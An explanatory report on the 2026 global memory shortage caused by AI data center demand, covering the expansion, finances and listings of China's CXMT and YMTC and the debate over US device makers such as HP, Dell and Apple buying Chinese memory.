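# Chinese memory makers' expansion during the 2026 AI memory shortage

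## Memory chips, the 2026 shortage and China's two large makers

Memory chips hold the data that a computer, phone or server is using or keeping for later. They ran short worldwide in 2026 because companies building AI data centers were buying so much of the output. Three firms make most of the world's working memory: Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In February 2026, with prices climbing at a record pace, China's two largest memory makers were planning the biggest expansions in their history, according to Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. The two are ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of Hefei and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) of Wuhan. American PC makers were by then considering buying Chinese memory, and whether they should be free to do so soon became an issue in Washington.

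### Three kinds of memory

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is fast memory that holds what a processor currently needs and loses its contents when the power goes off. Most DRAM is either DDR, used mainly in servers and desktop computers, or LPDDR, a low-power version used mainly in phones, tablets and laptops. A number marks the generation, so DDR5 is the successor to DDR4. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage.

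High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of DRAM. Ordinary DRAM chips sit side by side on a circuit board. USC's *DRAM Deficit* (2026) explains that to make HBM, a manufacturer stacks the chips, connects the layers with microscopic vertical links called through-silicon vias, and places the stack right beside the processor on a silicon base. Large AI models read terabytes of data per second, so a processor fed by ordinary DRAM would spend much of its time waiting for data.

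### From wafer to usable chip

Chipmakers produce memory chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut into individual chips. The usual measure of a plant's size is the number of wafers it can process in a month. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), puts CXMT's capacity at about 265,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025.

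Buyers want bits, though, and wafers are only an input to making them. The number of bits a plant can ship in a month is roughly its monthly wafer output times the bits that fit on each wafer times the yield, the share of chips that work. A more advanced process fits more bits on a wafer. Yield also varies a good deal. Wang and colleagues give 85 to 90% as the normal mature yield for the generation of DRAM that CXMT mostly makes, and they suspect that CXMT is still below that range.

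A new production line starts with low volume and poor yield, which improve during a period the industry calls the ramp. Even good chips must then pass qualification, the testing a device maker does before it accepts a supplier's chip in its products. TrendForce's *CXMT Lists on the STAR Market* (2026) describes the ramp and qualification as obstacles to turning a plant's nominal capacity into shipments. Chips may therefore reach buyers in quantity well after a plant "starts production".

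### How AI demand starves other buyers

The shortage begins with spending on AI data centers, which Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet raised from $217 billion in 2024 to about $360 billion in 2025, with an estimated $650 billion to follow in 2026 (Mochizuki, 2026, *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis*). Much of that money buys AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. One of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators carries 192 gigabytes of memory, six times what a powerful PC would need. A server rack with 72 of them uses as much memory as a thousand high-end phones.

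The three big makers could not add many wafers at short notice, so they moved some of their existing ones to HBM. The market researcher TrendForce, cited by Mochizuki, estimated that HBM would take 23% of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2026, up from 19% the year before. This shift matters because HBM uses far more silicon per bit. Micron told investors in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that a bit of HBM takes three times the wafer area of a bit of DDR5, and that the ratio rises with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 the company's head of operations was putting the ratio at more than three, according to S&P Global (2026). Part of the reason is that the chips in an HBM stack are larger and have to meet stricter requirements, so fewer of them pass. Stacking then ruins some of the good ones through cracks and bonding defects.

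As a rough illustration, suppose the industry can process only 100 wafers a year. In the first year, 19 are used for HBM and 81 for ordinary DRAM. In the second, 23 are used for HBM and 77 for ordinary DRAM, so the supply of ordinary DRAM falls by about 5%. The four wafers switched to HBM yield only as many bits as one and a third wafers of DDR5 would have.

Total supply did grow, but too slowly. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) forecast that DRAM supply would rise 16% in 2026, below the historical norm. Micron expected the industry's supply to grow around 20%, but still told investors that it could not meet demand in any of its markets.

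General-purpose server DRAM was the main driver of the jump in memory prices at the start of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026). HBM is only part of the explanation, and popular accounts overemphasize it. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) explains that as AI companies moved from training models toward running them for users, cloud providers needed ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and they aggressively ordered conventional memory modules of many sizes.

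Margins alone did not determine how the makers divided their wafers. Counterpoint found that by the last quarter of 2025 ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM, with operating margins in the 60% range. That was a reason to move some wafers back from HBM, but Micron, for one, had already agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Phone and PC makers would probably have gained little from any wafers that did move back, because cloud providers were willing to pay more and everyone else had to match them to keep an allocation.

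NAND ran short largely because AI servers need storage as well as memory. Drives for data centers made up 48% of NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, up from 26% a year earlier (Counterpoint Research, 2026). IDC describes a zero-sum game in which every wafer that goes to HBM is lost to a phone's memory or a laptop's solid-state drive. That is true of the phone's DRAM but only loosely true of the drive, because NAND is made on different production lines and competes with HBM mainly for factory space and investment money.

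New plants would ease the shortage, but they take years to build. In December 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its first new Idaho plant in mid-2027, even after just bringing the schedule forward. It planned to start building a second Idaho plant in 2026 and have it operating by the end of 2028. A New York site, where Micron planned to break ground in early 2026, would supply chips from 2030. Micron also said that cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, were taking longer to build in every region.

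### The shortage in February 2026

In November 2025, Dell and HP were warning of tight memory supply. Counterpoint then expected memory modules to cost 50% more by the middle of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025). Prices rose faster than forecast, and on February 5, 2026, Counterpoint estimated that DRAM and NAND prices had risen 80 to 90% from the previous quarter. A 64-gigabyte server module that cost $450 in the fourth quarter of 2025 now cost more than $900.

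TrendForce published similar figures three weeks later. Contract prices for conventional DRAM had risen 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise a further 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. Together, the two increases would nearly triple prices in six months.

The physical shortfall behind these prices was small. Mochizuki cites an estimate from GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, that supply fell short of demand by 4% for DRAM and 3% for NAND, though the true gap was probably larger because the estimate left out low inventories in some industries. A few percent can move prices this far because nobody can ship a phone or a PC without memory. Buyers' fear of running out also pushes prices up. Lenovo was stockpiling chips by November, and a Counterpoint analyst saw signs of panic buying among carmakers in February.

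Makers of cheap devices suffered most. Counterpoint thought DRAM could soon account for as much as 30% of the component cost of a low-end phone, up from 10% in early 2025. The Chinese outlet Jiemian reported that the phone maker Oppo had cut its 2026 shipment forecast by up to a fifth. A manager at a laptop company told Mochizuki that Samsung had begun reviewing supply contracts about once a quarter instead of once a year. In IDC's most pessimistic scenario in December, the PC market would shrink by 8.9% in 2026 and the smartphone market by 5.2%. By February 26, the outlook in IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) was worse than that scenario.

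### CXMT and YMTC before 2026

Both Chinese companies date from 2016, and both owe their start to public money.

GigaDevice, a Chinese chip design company, and an investment fund owned by the city of Hefei set up CXMT in May of that year, according to Caixin (2020). GigaDevice's founder, Zhu Yiming, wanted to enter a business that three foreign firms controlled through patents and large amounts of capital. Private investors thought it was too risky. The city took an 80% stake in the first phase of a planned 150 billion yuan project, the South China Morning Post reported.

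CXMT had money but no DRAM technology. Wang and colleagues write that its technology came from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed many of Qimonda's patents in 2019, and its leaders have said it obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired people who knew how to use them, including a former Qimonda vice president who had led development of the cell design that CXMT builds on. Other recruits came from American, Korean and Taiwanese chip companies. Some of that hiring remains contentious, and South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

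CXMT needed owners who would tolerate years of losses, which a private fund with a fixed deadline for returns probably would not have done. China's national chip fund and an investment fund of the phone maker Xiaomi joined a 15.65 billion yuan funding round in 2020. TrendForce puts the losses attributable to shareholders at 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that it still had an accumulated deficit of about 36.65 billion yuan.

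By 2025 CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker by capacity, shipments and sales, according to its listing prospectus, which Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026) summarizes. It still sold mainly ordinary memory, and mostly within China. LPDDR brought in 66% of its 2025 revenue and DDR 32%, while sales outside mainland China and Hong Kong made up 3%, as Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) reports from the same prospectus.

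YMTC began in Wuhan in July 2016. It grew out of an alliance between Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed technology group, and XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker that was already planning a NAND plant with support from the national chip fund, as Evertiq reported at the time. YMTC makes 3D NAND, which stacks storage cells in layers within a single chip, so adding layers lets the chip hold more data. It made China's first 3D NAND in 2017 and began mass-producing a 64-layer version in 2019, according to a company profile on a Tsinghua University careers site. By 2026 it was mass-producing 267-layer chips, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026).

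YMTC looked likely to become a supplier to Apple, which was testing its chips for the iPhone. In 2022 the US government put YMTC on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which exports of US-controlled items need a license. The Apple plan collapsed, and YMTC grew on Chinese demand, helped by Beijing's push for local suppliers. By the last quarter of 2025 it had 12% of world NAND revenue, level with Micron and the American firm SanDisk, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global NAND Memory Market Share* (2026). Separately from the Entity List, the Pentagon keeps the 1260H list of companies it deems Chinese military companies operating in the United States.

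### Why CXMT's share depends on the measure

Estimates of CXMT's size vary by a factor of two or more, mostly because they are based on different measures. The research firm Yole Group, cited by Nikkei Asia, gives it about 11.1% of the world's DRAM capacity, measured in wafers. Wang and colleagues put its 2025 share of wafers at about 13% in one place and 11% in another. The same analysis gives CXMT 9% of bits shipped that year.

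CXMT's share of revenue was lower still. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists CXMT at 4% in the second quarter of 2025, 5% in the third and 8% in the fourth. Its fourth-quarter figures for the three big makers match TrendForce's revenue shares. For the whole of 2025, Wang and colleagues put CXMT's revenue at about $8.6 billion and the combined DRAM revenue of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron at about $162 billion, which gives CXMT 5% of the four companies' total.

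The first drop, from wafer share to bit share, occurs because CXMT uses an older process than its rivals and probably has lower yields, so it gets fewer good bits from each wafer. The gap would be somewhat wider if its rivals didn't use many of their wafers for HBM, which lowers their bit output. Going by the 2025 figures, each percentage point of wafer share gave CXMT only 0.7 to 0.8 of a point of bit share, so expansion plans quoted in wafers probably overstate how much bit share it will gain.

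The second drop, from share of bits to share of revenue, comes from what CXMT sells. It had almost no HBM to offer and sold less server memory than its rivals, and these products bring in the most revenue per gigabyte. CXMT's lower prices also contributed, but this effect shrank as its average selling price rose 63% in the third quarter of 2025 and 68% in the fourth. By early 2026 it was only 5 to 10% below the big makers' prices. Counterpoint Research (2026) still expects some of the gap to last, with CXMT at 11% of bits and 9% of revenue in 2028.

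YMTC's share of NAND revenue is close to its share of wafer capacity, which Yole put at about 12% in 2025. This is probably partly because NAND has no premium product that sets the leaders apart the way HBM does in DRAM.

### Two stories meet

On February 9, 2026, the news site Semafor, citing Nikkei, reported that China's biggest memory makers planned to have new facilities online the following year. Semafor added that they would not lack customers, since American PC makers were considering Chinese chips as the shortage began to hurt. But according to Nikkei's own report, several industry executives expected the new capacity to serve mainly Chinese demand.

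The brief item included no figure for the new capacity and no date for the plants to start shipping in volume. It was unclear whether the extra chips would be enough to bring prices down, or whether US controls on chipmaking equipment would delay the plants. Beijing might also want some of the wafers for HBM to use with China's own AI processors, which would leave fewer for laptop memory. It was also unclear how far US rules would let an American company buy from CXMT or YMTC.

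## The case for expansion made by Chinese chipmakers and officials

CXMT set out its case for expansion in December 2025, when it applied to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies. In its draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), the company told investors that China is one of the world's main markets for DRAM, but that Chinese brands still supply little of what the country uses. It said its own capacity, though the largest in China, was far below domestic demand.

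CXMT also needed scale to make money. Much of the cost of making DRAM is the depreciation of buildings and machines, which a company bears no matter how few chips it sells. CXMT blamed its accumulated losses on research spending and on new lines whose depreciation had started before their output could cover it, an explanation that implies expansion would end the losses.

CXMT's 2025 accounts give this argument some support. Revenue rose from 24.2 billion yuan to 61.8 billion, while the prices of its main products rose 34%, so the company must have sold roughly 90% more memory, and it made a small profit. But prices had also risen 55% the year before, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from scale rather than the market.

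### Full plants and waiting customers

In February 2026, a person familiar with CXMT told Nikkei Asia that its plants in Hefei and Beijing were already running at full capacity and that customers, mainly local ones, wanted more as soon as possible. *长鑫科技重启 IPO* (Su, 2026), by an analyst at the brokerage Bank of China International, also described the plants as fully loaded. In November, CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told investors that utilization at the company's three plants had been steadily improving, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings as homegrown computing push gains* (Zhang, 2026). Utilization could not have improved if every line had been full since February, so most likely the older lines were full and newer ones were still ramping up.

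When YMTC's parent company applied for a stock market listing in August, Hwang (2026) reported in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* that YMTC's production lines were also running at nearly full capacity.

CXMT's customers include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which run large data centers; the PC maker Lenovo; and the phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Nikkei Asia took these names from a letter by China International Capital Corporation, the investment bank sponsoring CXMT's share sale. Some customers are also owners. Two Alibaba companies together held about 5% of CXMT before it listed, and a Xiaomi fund held 0.2%. At the listing, CXMT allotted 158 million yuan of shares to each of 18 companies that it did, or hoped to do, long-term business with. They included Alibaba's cloud arm, the phone maker Transsion and the telecoms firm ZTE, as well as suppliers such as Piotech, which makes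 chipmaking equipment.

Other evidence indicates that demand is real. Cao said in November that several major customers had signed long-term supply agreements. In *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*, Liang and Li quote a server maker's employee who said that availability now mattered more than price. Their sources also said that a major Chinese phone maker was buying more from local suppliers and that some companies already bought all their memory chips domestically. These sources are anonymous, and their figures can be rough. One put YMTC's first-quarter revenue at more than 20 billion yuan, but the figure in the later filing was 47 billion.

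### Why Beijing wants memory made at home

In its prospectus, CXMT makes a political argument as well as a commercial one. The company calls DRAM a cornerstone of the strategic security of China's information infrastructure and promises that its expansion will help safeguard the country's information and industry. It also expects the listing to benefit Chinese suppliers of design software, materials and equipment.

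Beijing subsidizes makers of phones and other devices that use memory produced in China, according to a Counterpoint analyst cited in CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. The subsidy helps CXMT and YMTC even if they receive none of it directly, because it lowers the effective price of their chips.

US restrictions strengthen Beijing's argument because they have cut Chinese companies off from foreign HBM and ended YMTC's hopes of supplying Apple. An article in the state-run Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether the US tightens its controls or relaxes them.

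The restrictions have not made domestic supply necessary for ordinary memory, though. Longsys, a Shenzhen company that turns memory wafers into finished storage products, buys wafers from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to Global Times' *China's memory chip companies post surging half-year earnings growth*. Chinese companies looking for DDR5 in 2026 mostly faced the same shortage as buyers elsewhere. But the restrictions also make Chinese buyers fear that Washington will cut off more products later. That fear is hard to measure, but it gives them a reason to keep a local supplier even when foreign chips are cheap.

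### The share sales and the profits

CXMT applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan to upgrade its production lines, improve its DRAM technology and research future kinds of memory. CRN Asia puts the line upgrades at 7.5 billion yuan, which leaves about 22 billion for the other two projects. None of the three is a new plant, so the application contains little information about how CXMT would pay for the large expansion that Nikkei Asia described.

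CXMT's share sale raised far more than its target. The shares sold for 8.66 yuan each and began trading on July 27, 2026, according to CXMT's listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026). At that price, the 6.69 billion new shares were worth about 57.9 billion yuan, and an option to issue more could take the total to 66.6 billion. In August CXMT passed Tencent to become China's most valuable listed company, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*.

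By then the shortage had transformed both companies' results. The figures below are in billions of yuan. CXMT's third-quarter profit comes from Chan (2026), *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼*, and its revenue for that quarter comes from Zhang. Su gives the earlier CXMT figures, and Hwang gives those for YMTC's parent.

| Company and period | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT, 2024 | 24.2 | −7.1 |
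| CXMT, 2025 | 61.8 | 1.9 |
| CXMT, first quarter of 2026 | 50.8 | 24.8 |
| CXMT, third quarter of 2026 | 118.7 | 54 |
| YMTC's parent, 2025 | 63.2 | 14.2 |
| YMTC's parent, first quarter of 2026 | 47.0 | 33.4 |

Even CXMT underestimated its earnings for the first half of the year. In May it expected to earn 50 to 57 billion yuan in that period (Wang Jinghan, 2026, *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*). In October it put its profit for the first nine months at 131 to 132.5 billion yuan (Li, 2026, *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit as AI-driven DRAM shortages fuel earnings*). Subtracting the third quarter leaves about 77 or 78 billion yuan for the first half.

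Growth came mainly from selling more memory in 2025, but mainly from higher prices in 2026. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (Park, 2026) reports Counterpoint figures showing that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was up 369% from a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped grew only about 4%. CXMT's revenue rose faster, by 613%, but most of the increase came from higher prices, which benefited every DRAM maker. Its share of world revenue was 9%, up from 5% a year earlier but down one percentage point from the second quarter.

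YMTC's parent company, CCSH, wants to follow CXMT onto the STAR Market and raise 33 billion yuan. It plans to spend 20.8 billion on upgrading YMTC's production lines and 12.2 billion on research, including next-generation NAND. The Shanghai exchange accepted the application on August 21, but this only opened its review (Nordqvist, 2026, *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*). Higher prices also explain much of YMTC's profit surge. The average price of its NAND in the first quarter was 173% above the 2025 average, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 35.3% to 76.8%.

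### State money or profits?

Shareholders and lenders probably provided most of the money for the buildings and equipment that CXMT brought into use in 2024 and 2025. The book value of its fixed assets rose from 84.5 billion yuan at the end of 2023 to 183 billion at the end of 2025. With two years of depreciation added back, about 138 billion yuan worth of buildings and equipment must have come into use. The company lost 5.3 billion yuan overall in those years, so profits could not have paid for them. Sales covered some of the cost, since depreciation takes no cash out of the business. At the end of March 2026, CXMT had liabilities of 196.6 billion yuan against assets of 388.2 billion.

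Many of CXMT's shareholders are public bodies. Just before the listing, an investment company of the city of Hefei held 11.7%, the second national chip fund held 8.7%, and an investment company of Anhui, Hefei's province, held 7.9%. Together these stakes make 28%, but the total public share is higher because the Hefei company is also a partner in CXMT's largest shareholder, a partnership with 21.7%, and the investment arms of several state banks own smaller stakes.

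CXMT says that it has no controlling shareholder. No shareholder controls it alone, since none owns a majority or can appoint most of the board, but the city, the province and the national fund together choose four of the 11 directors. The share register does not show whether the three act in concert.

Public money also went into individual plants. CXMT owns only 31% of Changxin Xinqiao and 32% of Changxin Jidian, its Beijing subsidiary. It controls both because other owners, including investment companies linked to Hefei and to a Beijing development zone, have agreed to vote with it. CXMT's gross margin in the third quarter was 89.5%, but its net profit was only about 45% of revenue. Tax, research and other costs account for part of the difference, and much of the rest is probably the other owners' share of the subsidiaries' profits.

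Chinese memory makers can fund much more of their next round of growth from profits. The 29.5 billion yuan that CXMT originally sought equals about seven weeks of profit at its third-quarter rate, and YMTC's parent earned slightly more in the first quarter than it hopes to raise. China's state pension funds bought about 7.5 billion yuan of shares in CXMT's listing, but they paid the same price as other investors.

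These profits depend on high prices, and CXMT warned investors that prices could not keep rising so steeply. Between 2015 and 2025, the price of a gigabyte of DRAM ranged from $1.78 to $7.89. CXMT noted that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were all planning large amounts of new capacity, and that it could start losing money again if AI demand fell short of expectations as those plants opened. State backing matters most in such a slump. CXMT made a heavy loss in 2023, when prices were near the bottom, but still nearly doubled its fixed assets over the next year.

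### The lawsuit and the "shackles"

On August 28, 2026, CXMT sued the Pentagon in a Washington federal court to be removed from its 1260H list of Chinese military companies. In its complaint, the company says it "designs, produces, and sells its DRAM chips for civilian and commercial use," according to The Standard's *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation*. CXMT also says it builds the chips to the standards of JEDEC, the industry body that sets DRAM specifications worldwide.

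CXMT also argues that the Pentagon blacklisted it without evidence or due process, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. The company says it spent more than a year supplying information to get off the list. In February the Pentagon published a notice removing it, then withdrew the notice the same day without explanation.

The JEDEC argument is a good answer to the Pentagon's original reasoning that the chips were "military grade", because a chip built to a public standard is not specialized defense hardware, though an army can still use it. It is a weaker answer to the grounds the Pentagon gave in June, which concern CXMT's ties to China's industry ministry and state-asset regulator, because a company can have such ties whatever it makes. Mark Shi, a Shanghai compliance lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms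 suing US Pentagon* (2026), expects the case to test whether such broad ties are enough for the label. CXMT's filings document large state shareholdings and a national-security purpose, but neither is evidence of military work.

CXMT has told the court that the designation damaged its business and reputation. A month earlier, it told investors that being on the list would have no material adverse effect on its daily operations or its ability to continue in business. Both statements can be true if the damage is small compared with CXMT's profits.

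Chinese officials and state media argue that the list hurts Americans too. When news broke in June that Apple was seeking clearance to buy from CXMT, the technology analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that the list had become "self-imposed shackles" on US companies (Qi 2026, *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips*). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said companies were seeking official approval because Washington might tighten the rules later, and that this raised their costs. Days earlier, the Commerce Ministry had demanded that the US stop adding companies to the list and said China would have to take countermeasures.

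Zhou's version is easier to defend than Ma Jihua's. Qi's article acknowledges that Apple may legally buy from CXMT, so American firms are holding back because of uncertainty and the risk to their reputation. It is also unclear how much they lose by doing so. If Chinese customers already want more chips than CXMT can make, taking the company off the list would let American firms compete for its chips but would not add to the supply, at least until new plants open.

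## The device makers' case for buying Chinese memory

On February 5, 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that four large PC makers, HP and Dell of the United States and Acer and Asus of Taiwan, were considering Chinese memory chips for the first time. Some summaries of the story mistakenly called all four American.

HP had begun qualifying CXMT's DRAM. According to Mishra's Reuters report, *HP, Dell, Acer and Asus mull using Chinese memory chips*, HP planned to watch the market until about mid-year. If DRAM was still scarce and prices were still rising by then, it would probably start buying, but only for products sold outside the United States. Dell was qualifying the chips too, because it feared that prices would surge throughout 2026. Taiwan News, in its own summary of the Nikkei story, reported that the tests did not commit Dell to buy, but that Dell saw CXMT as a potential "lifesaver" for the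 consumer electronics market.

Acer and Asus sought memory less directly, through Chinese contract manufacturers. PC brands have traditionally chosen their own processors, memory and displays, and left minor parts and assembly to contract manufacturers. As memory ran short, the brands began to rely on the Chinese manufacturers' contacts to find it. Asus asked its manufacturers to find memory for some notebook projects, and Acer was willing to accept Chinese chips if its manufacturers could get them.

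HP did not comment on the report, so its reason for leaving out the United States can only be inferred. US law did not stop HP from buying CXMT's chips, but CXMT was on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which mainly affects business with the Defense Department, and HP sells PCs to the US government. Keeping the chips out of every PC sold in the United States is simpler than tracking which PCs contain them, and it gives Congress less to object to.

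### From tests to a few notebooks

Qualifying a new DRAM supplier takes months of engineering, including signal-integrity testing, thermal work and platform validation, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*. Engineers check that data passes cleanly between memory and processor at full speed, that the chips stay reliable as the machine heats up, and that they work with a particular model's processor, circuit board and built-in software.

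An executive at a gaming PC company told Nikkei that qualification takes two quarters, which explains why HP began testing the chips before it knew whether it would need them. If HP had waited until mid-2026 to see how the shortage developed, it could not have used them until around the end of the year.

Several major PC makers finished qualifying CXMT's DRAM around midyear, and by early August HP, Acer and Asus were using it. Nikkei's sources said the quantities were "very limited" and the number of notebook models was small, according to Tom's Hardware's *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory*. None of the models was for sale in the United States. Wang (2026), in *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory*, describes them as budget notebooks. That makes sense, because PC makers were reserving scarce memory for premium models, and cheap laptops were probably the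 most likely to go without.

HP declined to comment and Asus did not respond. Acer did not deny the report. It would not name its suppliers but said it worked with several to make its supply chain more resilient.

Dell's position is less clear. In June, the headline of Liu (2026), *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron for homegrown CXMT and YMTC*, listed Dell, HP and the memory brand Corsair as already adopting Chinese-made DDR5. But Nikkei's August report named only HP, Acer and Asus as users. Dell may have approved the chips without putting them into notebooks, or used them in other products.

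There is little public sign that any of these purchases grew after August. In November HP said it was responding to memory costs with cheaper designs, new configurations and competitive sourcing, and would raise prices only after trying those (Ehsan, 2026, *HP Earnings*). "Competitive sourcing" could include buying from CXMT, but it could equally mean making existing suppliers compete with one another.

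### What memory costs HP

The best-known figure in the device makers' case comes from HP, which said in February that memory made up 35% of the cost of materials in a new PC, up from 18% the quarter before (Semafor, *RAM chip demand driving up PC costs, HP says*, 2026).

The 35% was probably a forecast for the year, not the share HP was already paying. HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, told analysts in November that memory and storage had made up 15 to 18% of materials cost at the start of the fiscal year, and that HP had expected the share to double during the year. Her figures cover storage as well as DRAM. The forecast was slightly too low. In *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*, Alspach (2026) reported from the same call that the share was close to 40% by the quarter that ended on October 31. HP expected memory and storage costs to keep rising in the next fiscal year, though more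 slowly.

Memory and storage's share of a laptop's cost understates how much their price has risen, because the total rises too. Suppose a laptop's parts cost $500, including $90 (18%) for memory and storage. If the other parts still cost $410, memory and storage must rise to about $273 to make up 40% of the total. That is about triple their original price, and it raises the cost of all the parts by 37%, to $683. HP's real costs will differ because it has also been changing its designs.

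HP has passed much of this on to customers. In the quarter to October 31, its PC division's revenue rose 14% even though it shipped 29% fewer units, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). Revenue per machine therefore rose about 60%, partly because HP sold more premium models. Businesses accepted the higher prices, and commercial revenue rose 23%, but consumer revenue fell 7%. The division's operating margin was only 3.0%, as Ehsan notes, so HP had little room to absorb further cost increases itself.

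HP therefore needs memory relief most in cheap consumer machines, which are also where CXMT's chips first appeared.

### Apple asks for an assurance

Apple's interest in Chinese memory became public in June. Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices by around 20% that month and called the cost of memory and storage "unsustainable", according to City AM's *Apple eyes blacklisted Chinese supplier to ease chip shortage*. It did not raise iPhone prices. Its shares fell by more than 6% after the announcement.

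Days later, the Financial Times reported that Apple was lobbying the Trump administration over CXMT. Six people familiar with the discussions said Apple had first approached the Commerce Department more than a month earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*). Apple had therefore been looking into Chinese memory well before it raised its prices.

Apple could already buy from CXMT legally, but it wanted a guarantee that the Commerce Department would not later add CXMT to the Entity List. According to City AM, officials had approved CXMT for the list in 2025 but had not put the decision into effect. The department had also set a precedent by listing YMTC in 2022.

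In early July, Bloomberg reported that Apple was in talks with both CXMT and YMTC. The Financial Times then reported that Apple had begun qualifying CXMT's DRAM but had not committed to using the chips. MacRumors' *Apple Begins Testing Controversial Chinese Memory Chips* (2026) describes a proposal that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, took to administration officials. Under the proposal, Apple would put Chinese memory only into devices for the Chinese market, leaving more chips from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for products sold elsewhere. Apple sought the blessing of officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to a Bloomberg article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026).

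By August Apple was testing CXMT's chips in iPhones and MacBooks. The Wall Street Journal, cited in MacRumors' *Apple Testing Chinese Memory Chips in iPhones and MacBooks* (2026), also reported early talks about supplying chips for devices sold in China. The export lawyer Kevin Wolf told the Journal that Apple could buy CXMT's standard parts and negotiate over price, but could not order custom chips, because US rules bar American companies from transferring technology to CXMT.

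This limit matters more to Apple than to a maker of budget notebooks. Apple usually has memory specially configured for its own processors. With standard parts, it might have to redesign some of its hardware or accept worse performance. An analyst quoted by CNBC and cited in Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026) also said CXMT remained "two to three generations" behind the three big makers. Redesigning a product around CXMT's memory would be a large risk for Apple because Washington could then cut off the supply, which helps explain why Apple wanted an assurance first.

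Apple does not seem to have received the assurance. A bipartisan group of senators asked it to rule out Chinese memory altogether, and in August Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration opposed the plan, according to a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. In September, TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) still described Apple as exploring the idea.

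### Why a fourth supplier is worth having

The best argument for buying Chinese memory is that it reduces the risk of running out. A laptop maker that is missing a memory chip loses the whole sale. At HP's latest quarterly revenue, losing 1% of PC sales this way would cost about $118 million a quarter. Qualifying another supplier almost certainly costs far less, but the engineering work takes two quarters, so a company that waits for an emergency will finish too late.

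A supply chain manager who works with HP and Asus told Nikkei that the companies did not want to neglect a potentially important source in such a tight market. An analyst cited in *Apple Sourcing iPhone 18 DRAM From CXMT Won't Fix Supply Or Pricing* (Sohail, 2026) thought a deal with CXMT would reduce Apple's risk of a shortage but would not solve the company's supply or price problems.

Competition from Chinese device makers strengthens the case for buying from CXMT. Lenovo and Xiaomi already do, and the gaming PC executive expected most of CXMT's new capacity to go to Chinese firms such as Lenovo and Huawei. If HP and Apple refuse to buy from CXMT, they will have three large DRAM suppliers to choose from, while their Chinese rivals will have four.

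The cost argument is weaker. HP's 35% figure is a good reason to want cheaper memory, but Nikkei's sources said CXMT's DRAM was no cheaper than Samsung's. Having a fourth supplier could still save buyers money by giving them more leverage in negotiations with the other three. MacRumors lists this leverage among the benefits for Apple.

A threat to buy elsewhere works only if the seller needs the sale. In 2026, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could sell data center companies any memory that Apple did not buy. In early August, MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026) reported that Apple's tactic had failed. Having CXMT as a qualified supplier would probably give device makers more bargaining power in the next slump, when sellers have to compete for orders again.

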